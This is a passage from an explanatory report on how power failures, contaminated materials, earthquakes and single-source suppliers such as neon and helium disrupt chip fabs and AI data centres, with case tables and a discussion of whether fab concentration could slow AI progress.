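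A shutdown also changes the machines. Many deposition and etching machines work in a vacuum at a controlled temperature. When the pumps and heaters stop, air and moisture leak into the chamber and stick to its walls, and pumping them out takes time. Residue from earlier wafers also coats the walls, and this coating can crack and shed particles as the chamber cools. A lithography machine has to return to a very stable temperature before it can print accurately.

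Engineers therefore have to requalify each machine. They run test wafers through it and measure the results before using it for production, as the analyst Arun Mampazhy explained to Singal (2026) in *Why chip fabs can’t afford to stop*.

The fab in the earlier example starts 1,000 wafers a day and has 112,000 in progress. An hour's stoppage delays 42 new wafers, but if it also ruins 2% of the wafers in progress, the fab loses 2,240, which is more than two days' production. The resulting gaps in deliveries are spread over almost four months, because some of the ruined wafers were days from leaving the fab and others had only just started.

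### Voltage dips and backup power

A dip too short for anyone in an office to notice can stop a chipmaking machine. The trade association SEMI has a standard for this, SEMI F47, which sets how long a machine must keep working at reduced voltage. Essentially all makers of chipmaking machines follow it and almost all fabs require it, according to Nguyen, in *SEMI F47*. The table compares its limits, as listed in PG&E's *Power Quality Bulletin Issue 3*, with those of the ITIC curve for computers:

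| Voltage compared with normal | Fab machines (SEMI F47) | Computers (ITIC) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 second | 10 seconds |
| 70% | Half a second | Half a second |
| 50% | 200 milliseconds | 20 milliseconds |

Fab machines have to withstand deep voltage dips ten times as long as those computers have to withstand, but shallow dips only a tenth as long. The dips in northern Virginia in 2024 were deeper than any in the table.

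Certified machines also stop during dips that they should survive. Mark Stephens, who leads SEMI's work on the problem, gives two reasons in *SEMI Voltage Sag Immunity Task Force Workshop held at SEMICON West*. Industrial power arrives in three phases, which are alternating voltages that peak one after another. First, the standard requires tests only with dips in one or two phases, but dips in all three cause up to 20% of downtime incidents. Second, manufacturers have commonly simulated dips between two phases with the easier of two permitted methods, which doesn't match real dips. The task force planned to vote in March 2026 on a revised standard that would make the realistic method the preferred one but keep tests with three-phase dips optional.

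SEMI describes the standard as a balance between immunity to dips and equipment cost. A fab could instead put the whole site behind a UPS, as many data centres do with their servers. PV Tech, writing about solar panel factories, calls this technically possible but too expensive per kilowatt for almost anyone except ultra-reliable data centres. A fab that draws 300 megawatts would need 60 to 150 of the large UPS units described earlier, which carry 2 to 5 megawatts each.

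Fabs therefore tend to protect only some of their equipment. When the memory maker Nanya lost power for 20 minutes in Taiwan in August 2024, its uninterruptible power supply kept most of the crucial equipment running, including lithography and etching. Managers then had to check whether the unprotected systems were damaged, according to Tom's Hardware's *Northern Taiwan power outage causes small impact on Micron and Nanya fabs*. Many fabs also have generators, but these take several seconds to start, so they can limit how far the machines cool but can't stop them from tripping.

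### Power and gas failures

In November 2024, a 24-minute power cut hit a fab in Taoyuan, Taiwan, owned by Vanguard, which makes older types of chip. TrendForce's *Power Cut Over 20 Minutes at Vanguard’s Taoyuan Fab on November 11th* (2024) estimated the loss at $2 million to $6 million and expected an effect on less than 5% of the quarter's output. The cut lasted about 0.02% of the quarter, so the share of output affected could have been up to 250 times the share of time without power. Vanguard had idle capacity that it could use for urgent orders.

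Samsung's fab in Austin, Texas, was shut down for much longer. During a winter storm in February 2021, the local electricity company asked several chipmakers to shut down so that homes would have power. Samsung's fab stopped on 16 February. Shilov wrote in *Samsung's S2 Fab Shutdown in Texas Expected to Impact 1% to 2%* that a controlled shutdown typically causes no production losses. KED Global reported that week that Samsung had time to prepare and suffered no significant damage.

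Both were too optimistic. Kim (2021) reported that Samsung later told investors the shutdown had affected about 71,000 wafers and cost 300 to 400 billion won, or up to $360 million. The fab was back to 90% production on 31 March, six weeks after it stopped. Samsung had sent about 300 employees to help, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics' US Austin Plant Resumes Normal Operations After 6-Week Shutdown*. The warning may still have been useful. According to ChannelNews' *Texas Power and Water Outages Cost Samsung Over $347 Million*, Samsung executive Han Seung-hoon mentioned it when explaining that the fab had recovered sooner than the company expected.

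A fab can also stop while its own power is on. In September 2025, TSMC's fab in Arizona lost its supply of industrial gases. TSMC has confirmed only that a supplier had a power outage, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms September power outage at Fab 21 in Arizona*. The other details come from the journalist Tim Culpan's unnamed sources, in Culpium's *TSMC Arizona Outage Saw Fab Halt, Apple Wafers Scrapped*. Culpan reported that the supplier was Linde, that the fab stopped for at least a few hours, and that TSMC scrapped thousands of wafers. His sources expected the fab's customers, which include Apple, Nvidia and AMD, to notice almost nothing.

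Culpan also suggested that the outage may have contributed to the 99% fall in the Arizona unit's quarterly profit, to $1.4 million. TSMC attributed the fall to the start of construction on another part of the site. Both may have contributed, but no published figure shows how much each did. The fab's generators couldn't help because the failure was in Linde's plant. In Taiwan, TSMC runs much of its own gas supply.

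### Contaminated materials

A contaminated batch of photoresist caused the largest loss in TSMC's published record, as a share of a quarter's revenue, without shutting down a fab. In January 2019, the company found that the photoresist, which is used in lithography, contained a foreign polymer. Engineers noticed only when the yield of finished wafers fell, and by then, many wafers had already gone through the process (TSMC, 2019). Scrapping them reduced that quarter's revenue by about $550 million, or 7.5% of the $7.3 billion to $7.4 billion that TSMC had forecast before the incident.

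TSMC expected to replace all the scrapped wafers in the following quarter, so its final cost was much smaller than the missing revenue. In its annual report, TSMC recorded a loss of NT$3.4 billion, or about $110 million.

Contamination can also affect several fabs at once, so a second plant offers no protection if both use the same bad material. From late January 2022, contamination disrupted two plants in different parts of Japan, Yokkaichi and Kitakami, where Kioxia and Western Digital jointly make flash memory. Western Digital (2022) first put its own loss at 6.5 exabytes or more of memory (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes), then raised the figure to about 7 exabytes three weeks later. The plants returned to normal operations in late February, but most of the shortfall was expected over two quarters as they worked back up to full output. Western Digital did not state what share of its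 production this was.

### Earthquakes

Taiwan's fabs are built for earthquakes. After a magnitude 7.2 earthquake on 3 April 2024, more than 70% of TSMC's machines were working again within 10 hours, and more than 80% in newly built fabs, according to Chen and Lin. The fabs kept their power, and the EUV machines were undamaged. TrendForce's *TSMC to Recognize NTD 3 Billion Earthquake Loss* (2024) reports that all the fabs were operating normally within three days. The earthquake cost TSMC NT$3 billion after insurance, or 0.4% of the quarter's revenue of NT$673.5 billion (TSMC, 2024).

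A magnitude 6.4 earthquake on 21 January 2025 cost TSMC more, about NT$5.3 billion after insurance. A weaker earthquake can do more harm because magnitude describes an earthquake at its source, not the shaking at a particular factory. TSMC's buildings had no structural damage and production was normal within days, but the earthquake and its aftershocks spoiled wafers in progress. TSMC (2025) expected the quarter's revenue to be near the bottom of its forecast of $25 billion to $25.8 billion. That range is about 3% wide, so the earthquake probably reduced the quarter's revenue by less than 3%.

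On 28 July 2026, a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck Kumamoto, in southern Japan, where TSMC and Sony have neighbouring fabs. TSMC's subsidiary there, JASM, makes older types of chip, not AI accelerators. It resumed operations the same evening, though engineers were still checking the machines, according to Mint's *Japan's quake shakes Kumamoto, the city anchoring TSMC's ₹1.91 lakh crore expansion*. Production returned to its earlier level on 3 August, six days after operations resumed, according to Toyo Keizai's *震度7の熊本地震の揺れで示された半導体産業の耐震力*.

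Sony's image sensor fab stayed shut for a week after a major earthquake, restarted in stages from 4 August and was fully operational about three weeks after the quake, according to PetaPixel's *Sony's Sensor Factory Is Back to Full Operation After Major Earthquake* (2026).

### An explosion and a computer virus

On 14 October 2026, the neck of a gas cylinder exploded while workers were unloading the cylinder from a truck at Intel's Fab 28 in Kiryat Gat, Israel. Two people died and a third was injured, according to Globes' *Kiryat Gat explosion proves costly for Intel*. The fab, which makes server processors, closed for about two weeks. Intel expected to lose about $300 million of revenue in the fourth quarter, or about 2% of the $15 billion to $16 billion it expected for the quarter, and a similar amount in the first quarter of 2027, according to The Standard's *Intel shares drop 18% on Israel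 factory blast, PC weakness*. Two weeks after the explosion, staff were still working out which wafers in the fab were usable.

Software can stop many machines without damaging any of them. In August 2018, staff at TSMC made a mistake while installing software for a new machine, and a virus spread through the company's network. About 80% of the affected machines were working again within two days, and TSMC (2018) expected the rest to be working on the third day. The company estimated that the outbreak would delay 3% of the quarter's revenue until the next quarter.

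### Do brief stoppages cause lasting shortages?

Singal writes that even brief disruptions can cause weeks of recovery and affect supply chains around the world. The known cases support the part about weeks of recovery better than the part about supply:

| Case | Recovery | Loss | Share of the company's quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virus, TSMC, 2018 | 80% of affected machines in two days | Shipments delayed by a quarter | 3% of revenue |
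| Photoresist, TSMC, 2019 | Wafers replaced in the next quarter | $550 million of revenue, mostly delayed | 7.5% of revenue |
| Power and water cuts, Samsung Austin, 2021 | Six weeks to reach 90% | 71,000 wafers affected; up to 400 billion won | Not stated |
| Contamination, Kioxia and Western Digital, 2022 | About a month, then a gradual return to full output | About 7 exabytes for Western Digital | Not stated |
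| Earthquake, TSMC, April 2024 | Over 70% of machines in 10 hours; all fabs in three days | NT$3 billion | Cost equal to 0.4% of revenue |
| 24-minute power cut, Vanguard, 2024 | Not stated | $2 million to $6 million (estimate) | Under 5% of output |
| Earthquake, TSMC, January 2025 | A few days | NT$5.3 billion | Cost equal to 0.6% of revenue |
| Gas supply, TSMC Arizona, 2025 | Hours (Culpan) | Thousands of wafers (Culpan) | Not stated |
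| Earthquake, JASM, 2026 | Six days | Not stated | Not stated |
| Earthquake, Sony, 2026 | About three weeks | Not stated | Not stated |
| Explosion, Intel, 2026 | Restart planned after two weeks | About $600 million of revenue over two quarters | 2% of revenue in each |

The percentages are only roughly comparable, because the earthquake figures are costs after insurance, while those for the virus, the photoresist and the explosion are delayed or lost revenue. No loss exceeded 8% of the company's quarterly revenue where that revenue is known. The April 2024 earthquake is the clearest case of a quick recovery, as most machines were running again in less than a day. In the virus and photoresist cases, TSMC expected to make up the delayed output within a quarter.

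Samsung's shutdown was larger relative to the wider market. The Austin fab made about 5% of the world's output on 300-millimetre wafers, according to TrendForce figures that Shilov cites. If it had made nothing for the whole six weeks, the world would have lost a little over 2% of one quarter's output.

Whether a loss turns into a shortage depends heavily on spare capacity. Suppose that a fab normally uses a share u of its capacity and then stops completely. After it restarts, it can clear the backlog only with the capacity it doesn't normally use, so

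time to catch up = length of the stoppage × u / (1 − u)

After a two-week stoppage, a fab that normally runs at 70% of capacity catches up in less than five weeks. At 90% it needs 18 weeks, and at 98% almost two years. This calculation leaves out ruined wafers and help from other fabs, but it shows why the same accident does much more harm when demand is high.

Intel was in this position in 2026. Its other fabs can make similar chips, but they were already struggling to meet demand and couldn't fully replace the output lost in the Fab 28 explosion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Deadly Intel Fab 28 explosion causes two-week shutdown, to cost $600 million*. Intel expects its data centre chips to remain in short supply through the first half of 2027, according to MarketBeat's *Intel Sees Data Center Chip Shortage Lasting Into 2027 Despite Capacity Push*. The explosion worsened this shortage,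 but the cause was demand that had already outgrown Intel's factories.

Prices can rise before there is a shortage. Tom's Hardware reports that memory prices rose after a one-hour power cut at a Micron fab in 2020. An earthquake hit the area a few days later and prices jumped again, so the power cut alone can't explain the whole rise.

None of these cases involved a long, region-wide power failure. Expansión's *El precio eléctrico de la IA* (2026) points out that backup systems help with brief cuts but can't solve a general electricity shortage. It also cites a UBS estimate that TSMC had about 70% of the contract chipmaking market in 2025. If most of TSMC's fabs lost power for weeks, there would be far too little spare capacity elsewhere to replace them.

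### Why some recoveries take months

Sony's Kumamoto fab went through two severe earthquakes ten years apart. In 2016, the damage was so bad that the sky was reportedly visible from the cleanroom, and full recovery took three and a half months, according to Toyo Keizai. Sing Tao Headline's *Sony熊本厂下周二起分阶段复工 预期8月中旬恢复正常产能* (2026) says the fab took more than three months to restart and another two to reach normal output. After the 2026 earthquake, PetaPixel reported no damage to the building or machinery, and recovery took about three weeks.

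Physical damage is therefore one clear cause of a long recovery. After a fire at one of its fabs in 2021, the Japanese chipmaker Renesas needed more than three months to recover. Better construction can reduce the damage. TSMC says in its 2024 annual report that it has improved how it anchors machines and isolates them from shaking, and that it builds these improvements into new fabs. This may be why the newly built fabs did better in April 2024.

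The Austin fab shows that a long loss of power and water can also be enough. In Taiwan, the power stayed on after the 2024 earthquake, so most machines didn't have to start from cold. Danish Faruqui of the consultancy Fab Economics told Singal that after a seven-day strike, a fab making older 28-nanometre chips might need two weeks to return to full production, and one making 3-nanometre chips four to six weeks. These are only estimates, but they suggest that the newest fabs may recover slowly from a long stop even if they recover quickly from a short shock.

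Recovery from an earthquake can also depend on how soon specialists arrive. According to Toyo Keizai, several fabs ask the machine makers for help at once, and few engineers can check a lithography machine.

### What companies don't disclose

Two days after the explosion at Fab 28, Intel had not said whether the blast had affected production (Hsiao, 2026, *Intel silent on Israeli Fab 28 output after deadly blast*). Investors learned of the two-week closure only when Intel published its quarterly results. The company did not disclose how many wafers it lost or when the fab would be back at full capacity.

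Short interruptions are even harder to count. TSMC acknowledges in the same annual report that power cuts, dips and surges have sometimes interrupted its operations, but doesn't list them. Listed companies have a strong reason to report events that change their revenue forecasts, but much less reason to report smaller ones. The table is therefore probably missing small events, so it understates how often fabs stop and overstates the average cost of a stoppage.

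A few small incidents become public because people can see them. After a fire on the roof of Vanguard's Taoyuan fab in August 2026, the company announced that there had been no major disruption to production (Chen, 2026, *Vanguard says Taoyuan fab fire did not disrupt production*). An equally harmless fault inside a cleanroom would probably never have reached the news.

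## Suppliers with no quick replacement

A working fab has to stop if it runs out of a gas or chemical it can't get elsewhere. Some of what fabs and data centres need comes from a single company, and some comes mostly from one country. One of these dependencies is much harder to get around than the other, though news reports often call both bottlenecks.

A sole source is a supplier whose product nobody else can currently make to the required standard. ASML is the sole source of EUV lithography machines. In a concentrated market, one company or country has a large share, but others make the same product and can expand, so a large market share doesn't show how much harm a failure would do. In July 1993, an explosion at a Sumitomo Chemical factory in Japan cut off most of the world's supply of a resin for packaging memory chips. Gwern Branwen's *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay written largely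 around 2012, quotes one report putting the factory's share at 60% and another putting it above 90%. Yet the industry found plenty of alternatives within a week.

### Stocks and switching times

A dependency is more serious when there are fewer suppliers, buyers hold less stock, and new suppliers take longer to qualify. To qualify a supplier, a fab tests the new material in its own process before using it on products.

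A shortage ends when the old supply returns or a new one is ready, whichever comes sooner. It happens at all only if the stock runs out before then:

length of shortage = the shorter of (disruption, time to switch) − time the stock lasts

For a buyer whose stock lasts three months, this gives:

| Disruption | Time to switch | Shortage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 12 months | None |
| 8 months | 2 months | None |
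| 8 months | 5 months | 2 months |
| 8 months | 12 months | 5 months |

Stocks last longer if only part of the supply has stopped, or if a fab recycles what it uses. A buyer with three months' stock that loses a third of its deliveries can keep going for nine months. A fab that recovers 80% of a gas needs only a fifth as much fresh gas, so the same tank lasts five times as long.

Some materials, however, can't be stored for long. Photoresist spoils within months. Liquid helium lasts only about 45 days in its transport container before it boils off, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Khủng hoảng heli bủa vây ngành chip và bán dẫn*.

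If a fab's gas supplier fails, production stops when the gas runs out. A fab that loses a machine supplier keeps producing with the machines it has, but it can't expand and will eventually struggle to get spare parts.

### From lithography machines to transformers

EUV machines are the clearest case of reliance on a single supplier, ASML. ASML itself relies on sole suppliers, including Zeiss for the mirrors and TRUMPF for the lasers. NFTC (2025), an American trade association, writes that chip equipment companies rely on critical inputs with sole global sources outside the US. It was arguing against tariffs on those inputs, but the description fits EUV machines well. A competitor would need many years to develop an equivalent machine.

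Fabs can partly compensate by using existing machines differently. TSMC is converting equipment from 5-nanometre to 3-nanometre production and can shift some work between generations, according to its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). The company plans its needs with equipment makers well in advance and said in July that it foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion.

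*TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025) puts Taiwan's share of the world's capacity for the most advanced chips at over 90%. Samsung and Intel also make advanced chips, but a design for one company's process doesn't work in another's. Moving an accelerator to a different manufacturer means redoing much of the design and testing it again, which can easily take more than a year. A new manufacturer would need far longer, since even TSMC takes five to seven years to develop a new generation of its process, build the capacity and reach high volume. In practice, TSMC is therefore often the only source for a company that needs more accelerators this year.

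SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) lists HBM base dies among the uses of the company's 3-nanometre process. A base die is the chip at the bottom of a memory stack that connects it to the processor. A long stoppage at TSMC could therefore delay some of the three companies' memory as well as the processors.

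Intel's EMIB is emerging as a second source of advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said in October that TSMC's own method, CoWoS, was still customers' first choice, according to udn's *「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026). Morningstar's *TSMC earnings* argues that investors worry too much about TSMC losing customers to EMIB. The competition is good for supply security, but a company would have to redesign its package to switch.

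Several obscure materials are also hard to replace. A few companies, most of them Japanese, make nearly all the photoresist for EUV lithography. Nittobo, also Japanese, dominates the supply of a glass cloth that stops the base of a large chip package from warping. Fabs use bromine in forming circuits, and South Korea gets 90% of its imported bromine from Israel, according to Tom's Hardware's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock*.

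Data centre companies may wait years for large transformers and gas turbines because demand has filled the manufacturers' order books, even though none of the manufacturers has failed. Many companies make large transformers, and three dominate the market for large gas turbines. A company building a new site can get around a late turbine with smaller turbines, gas engines or a grid connection. A site that loses a large transformer has fewer choices, because large transformers are usually built for a particular place. It needs a spare, a repair or a second supply path, like the one that kept Meta's servers running during the three-month transformer failure in 2023.

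### Neon after the invasion of Ukraine

Older lithography machines, which still print many of the layers on advanced chips, use neon in their lasers. Steelmakers separate air to get oxygen for their furnaces and can collect neon as a by-product, which specialist companies then purify.

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, two Ukrainian companies, Ingas and Cryoin, supplied 45 to 54% of the world's semiconductor-grade neon, according to TechCentral's *Neon gas crisis threatens world's chip supplies* (2022). Both stopped production. Other estimates of Ukraine's share were higher; KPMG's *Russia-Ukraine war* (2022) gives 70 to 80% of all neon. The US International Trade Commission expected a substantial impact on the market, and noted that neon prices had reportedly risen more than 600% after Russia occupied Crimea in 2014. Russia threatened supplies further in mid-2022 by announcing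 limits on its own exports of such gases, according to the optics society SPIE.

Prices soared again, but no major chipmaker reported closing a fab for lack of neon. One likely reason is that the 2014 crisis had served as a warning. Jabil, a contract electronics manufacturer, told its customers that the big chipmakers held enough neon for 6 to 12 months and had developed alternative sources after earlier disruptions. A six-month stock would last a year if half the supply disappeared. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre found estimates of chipmakers' stocks ranging from 1 to 12 months.

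Other suppliers could also expand during that year. The Royal Society of Chemistry notes that China was already a significant supplier and that facilities in other countries could produce more. A South Korean steelmaker had begun a neon project in January 2022, a month before Russia invaded Ukraine. The neon market was concentrated, but any country with large steelworks can in principle collect the gas.

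### Quartz after Hurricane Helene

Silicon wafers are cut from a crystal grown from a pot of molten silicon. The pot, called a crucible, has to be made of extremely pure quartz, or it would contaminate the silicon. By common estimates, 70 to 90% of the world's purest quartz comes from mines around Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina.

Hurricane Helene flooded the area in late September 2024, and both mining companies there stopped work. The larger one, Sibelco, found only minor damage to its plants and restarted about two weeks later. The industry had enough quartz, crucibles and finished wafers in stock to cover the gap, though many commentators had feared a long interruption to chipmaking.

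The outcome is only weak evidence that the chip industry could cope without Spruce Pine, because the disruption was so short that nobody had to switch to another source. The disruption showed that stocks could last more than two weeks, but not whether other mines could replace Spruce Pine for a year.

### Helium during the war on Iran

The helium shortage of 2026 has been a much longer test. Fabs use helium to cool wafers inside machines, to find leaks in vacuum chambers and to carry other gases. At Polar Semiconductor, a Minnesota chipmaker, 40 to 50% of the machines use it, according to CBS News' *Helium in short supply as Iran war continues, with spot prices tripling*. Neon could replace helium for some uses but might cost 10,000 times as much, the physicist Moses Chan says in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026).

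Qatar produced 63 million of the world's 190 million cubic metres of helium in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*. Qatari production stopped in early March after Iranian strikes on the Ras Laffan gas complex. *A Helium Shortage Is About to Hit the Chip Industry* (Small, 2026) reports that the closure of the Strait of Hormuz also trapped about 200 of the special containers that carry liquid helium, and that moving them back into position could take months.

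Asian chipmakers looked badly exposed. South Korea had bought 64.7% of its imported helium from Qatar in 2025. Taiwan's chipmakers got nearly 88% of their rare-gas imports there, up from 46% four years earlier, according to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026). Taiwan's dependence on Qatar had therefore grown while the neon crisis was pushing the industry to diversify.

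In March, Tom's Hardware wrote that fabs were weeks away from being affected by the lost helium supply. The helium consultant Phil Kornbluth warned that month that if the outage lasted more than about two weeks, gas distributors might have to move equipment and revalidate suppliers, which could take months.

*The Iran War's Helium disconnect update*, by the analyst Hutcheson (2026), found no measurable effect on chip sales or production ten weeks into the war. At the end of July, chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan had still avoided broad disruptions, according to *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (Wang, 2026). In early November, Sophia Hayes, a chemist at Washington University in St. Louis, told Marketplace that she hadn't heard of any company shutting a plant. udn reports that TSMC's third-quarter revenue rose 16.2% to $46.7 billion, more than the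 company had forecast in July.

Recycling explains part of this. TSMC recovers 80 to 90% of the helium it uses, according to Hutcheson, so its stocks last five to ten times as long as they would without recycling. Intel and Micron already bought most of their helium in the US. The US and Canada together produced 46% of the world's supply in 2025, more than Qatar's 33%, and they could redirect some of it. *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026) reports that by July the US had become the leading source of helium and similar gases for all three.

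Chipmakers could also outbid other users, because helium is a small part of the cost of a chip. They use about a fifth of the world's helium, so even with a third of the supply gone, the rest was more than three times what they needed. Spot prices tripled, but GlobalFoundries, a large American chipmaker, expected higher supply costs to take only about half a percentage point off its profit margin each quarter. Much of the shortage fell on buyers with less money. One supplier offered a University of Chicago laboratory half the amount it had used the year before, and the staff had to consider which of their research machines to give up.

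Kornbluth's warning may still have been right about the distributors. Helium routes did change completely, which took months. The fabs had enough stored and recycled helium to keep running during that time, a factor missing from many of the headlines in March.

Qatar expects to need at least three years to bring Ras Laffan back to full operation, according to CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think*. Meanwhile, suppliers are emptying the underground caverns where they store helium. The US government has no reserve to release because it sold its own in 2024. One of Polar's three suppliers has started rationing helium, and Polar's president told CBS News that the fab would have to shut down without it.

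Rich Brooke, a former executive at the gas company Air Liquide, told CBS News that chipmakers in countries such as South Korea and Taiwan had traditionally had only two qualified sources of helium, Qatar and the American company Exxon. Most American helium comes from a single facility in Wyoming. A fab that has lost its Qatari supply may therefore depend on that facility until it qualifies another source.

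### Does concentration make chip progress easy to slow?

Branwen used cases like these to argue that governments could slow the progress of computing by regulating fabs. The essay was mainly about brain emulation, the idea of simulating a human brain in detail on a computer, which would need enormous computing power. Its argument has four steps:

1. The pace of hardware progress affects which kinds of AI people can build, and when.
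2. A small number of factories make the world's advanced chips.
3. Those factories are vulnerable to disruption.
4. Whoever can influence the factories can therefore influence the pace of progress.

The claim about hardware is now easier to defend. Nobody has emulated a human brain, but frontier AI also turned out to need enormous amounts of computing.

The claim about concentration has also held up. Branwen cites 20 manufacturers for an old generation of chips but only five for the newest at the time. Taiwan's share of over 90% suggests an even narrower industry today. Branwen attributes this to economies of scale, since a new fab costs billions and has to sell huge numbers of chips to pay for itself. Disrupting the large fabs would not lead to many small ones, because they couldn't compete.

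The evidence on vulnerability is mixed. Branwen's best examples are power failures at Toshiba's flash memory plants in Japan. In December 2010, a voltage drop of 0.07 seconds cut a plant's output for the quarter by an estimated 20% and the world's by 7.5%. In June 2019, a 13-minute outage cut the world's quarterly output by an estimated 16%. That is far more than the roughly 2% calculated earlier for Samsung's six-week shutdown in Texas, so even a short interruption at some factories can have a large effect. But each loss was equivalent to only days or weeks of world production, a small delay compared with the years between generations of chips.

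The resin explosion mainly raised prices. The spot price of memory, which buyers without long-term contracts pay, rose from $39 to $89 a megabyte in four weeks. Speculators had rushed to buy, although substitutes for the resin were available. The shortage that followed lasted until the end of 1995, but an industry analyst whom Branwen quotes says it had been developing before the explosion and lasted so long for other reasons.

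Floods in Thailand in 2011 did more lasting harm. They hit a region with about a quarter of the world's capacity for making hard drives, and the storage company Backblaze didn't pay its pre-flood price per gigabyte again until September 2013. Branwen expected prices to start halving every year again from their new, higher level, without catching up to the old trend. That would have put a 3-terabyte drive at $75 in August 2013, but it cost $130.

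The floods can't explain all of that. In 2017, long after the factories had recovered, prices were still falling more slowly than before the floods. Mergers had left only three makers of hard drives, which weakened competition, and manufacturers may have been running out of cheap ways to improve the technology.

Branwen also doubted that a chip manufacturer could survive losing one or two fabs, and cited TSMC's revenue of $14 billion in 2010. This part of the argument is weaker now, because TSMC took in $40.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone and held $110 billion in cash and securities. Some of the economic models Branwen cites predicted that new fabs would become unprofitable between 2015 and 2025, but TSMC plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on new capacity and equipment this year.

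The vulnerability of factories therefore isn't enough to show that disrupting them would give anyone control over AI progress. Stocks, recycling and alternative suppliers absorbed the loss of about half the world's chip-grade neon and a third of its helium. To slow progress for years, a disruption would have to outlast all of these and affect something nobody else can make. The closest examples are EUV machines and the most advanced chips. Governments do have influence over the few companies involved, as Branwen says, but past accidents don't show that using it would be easy.

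### New fabs in the US, Japan and Germany

Governments have responded to this concentration by paying chipmakers to build elsewhere. TSMC's fabs abroad differ greatly in how much they matter for AI:

| Place | Products and plans |
|---|---|
| Arizona | 4-nanometre chips now; 3-nanometre chips from the third quarter of 2027; later fabs for 2 nanometres and below, and packaging |
| Kumamoto, Japan | Older types for image sensors and cars now; 3-nanometre chips in a second fab from 2028 |
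| Dresden, Germany | Older types for cars and industry, in a fab under construction at the end of 2025 |

Arizona is currently the only partial alternative to Taiwan for advanced chips. In July, TSMC raised its planned investment there by $100 billion to $265 billion, but the schedule depends on the market. TSMC will still start making its newest generation of chips in Taiwan, because its production teams have to work closely with research staff there.

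Taiwan's share of advanced chip capacity will probably fall slowly. TSMC is planning 13 new fabs there and five or six abroad, according to 周 in *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心*. If they were all the same size, about 70% of the new capacity would be in Taiwan, and the island's share would fall from 90% to about 80% by the time total capacity had doubled. This estimate is rough because the 13 include packaging plants.

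TSMC's results in Arizona show that it can move a process abroad. In October 2024, the head of the Arizona unit said its early yield was about four percentage points above that of comparable fabs in Taiwan. But TSMC had already spent more than two years perfecting the process in Taiwan, as Patel and colleagues point out. Smaller chips also have a higher yield in any factory, and according to the same paper, most of Arizona's early chips were about 1 cm², while Nvidia's GPUs are close to 8 cm².

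Building a fab on another continent avoids the risks of having fabs close together. TSMC's Taiwanese fabs are all within three hours' drive of one another, so the same earthquake or electricity shortage can affect several of them. Taiwan also depends on imported gas for much of its power, and in April 2026 its government had secured supplies through at least May. Arizona doesn't share these risks, but Japan is less of an improvement because it also has earthquakes, such as the one in Kumamoto.

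Dependencies further up the supply chain are harder to remove. At the end of 2025, most of TSMC's raw material suppliers had not set up facilities in Arizona, so the fab there still relied largely on materials and engineers from Asia. TSMC says that in Taiwan it can get anything it needs within an hour. Local suppliers can also introduce new weaknesses. The Arizona fab stopped in 2025 because a local gas plant failed.

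Being in the US helps a fab get helium, because the country produces so much of it. But TSMC's 3-nanometre fabs in Arizona, Kumamoto and Taiwan will all need EUV machines from ASML, which use mirrors from Zeiss. If either company stopped deliveries, TSMC would have to delay its expansion in all three places.

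## Maintenance and the dependence on people

Delivering a spare part is only half of a repair. Somebody also has to find out which part failed, take it out and fit the new one. Wen, Markowitz and colleagues (2026), in *HardwareDx*, describe how this works at Google:

1. Monitoring software notices errors and takes the machine out of service.
2. The machine goes through stress tests that last many hours. If it passes, it returns to work.
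3. If it fails, software works out which of its 100 or more replaceable parts is probably faulty.
4. A technician carries out the repair that the software prescribes, and the tests start again.

When a processor seems faulty, technicians first try the simplest repair, which is to take it out and put it back in (reseating). If that doesn't help, they replace the processor, and then the motherboard. After too many unsuccessful rounds, an expert takes over the diagnosis.

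Google now uses an AI model, also called HardwareDx, to find the faulty part. In a trial against an older system of hand-written rules, it cut the average repair time by 18% on machines with H100 GPUs and by 16% on machines with TPUs. The H100 figure comes from only 225 repairs, so the true saving could be from about 3% to 33%. The model raised the share of cases diagnosed automatically to 94% for the H100 machines and 83% for the TPU machines, but technicians still did the physical work.

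Software can also get a training job running again without repairing the hardware. *SIGMA* (2025) reports that on a cluster of about 2,000 accelerators, software resolved 43% of hardware failures without staff in March 2025 and 98% in July. The broken servers still had to wait for an outside company to service their accelerators.

Staff also prevent failures by replacing ageing batteries, generators and switches before they break. *How to Integrate Digital Twin and Virtual Reality in Robotics Systems?* (2023) cites an estimate that such regular maintenance avoids 30 to 40% of the system timeouts that infrastructure failures would otherwise cause. Staff test the coolant too, and prepare the cooling towers for frost, the job that went wrong before the CME trading outage.

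### How many people a data centre employs

A data centre needs few permanent workers for its cost. Information Age's *Meta’s robots threaten data centre jobs* cites an analysis by the firm DCGeeks, which found that AI data centres typically employ 15 to 300 people, with about one worker for every $33 million invested in a large, efficient site. Meta expects 1,000 permanent jobs at its $50 billion Hyperion site in Louisiana.

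Such numbers are uncertain. For a planned site in Queensland, Australia, the DCGeeks ratio gives about 700 jobs, while the developers promise 1,400. Developers have a reason to promise many jobs, but the lower figures may leave out people who work for outside firms. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites an IBM report that 2 to 5% of the hardware failed each month and that many repairs required the vendor's help.

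Much of the maintenance work is replacing equipment that hasn't failed. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) estimates that a one-megawatt data centre in space would need about 400 maintenance operations a year. Only 70 of these would deal with failed or worn-out parts, and the rest would be planned upgrades to newer hardware. A data centre on the ground would have different failure rates, but it also replaces working chips when better ones arrive.

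### How long accelerators last

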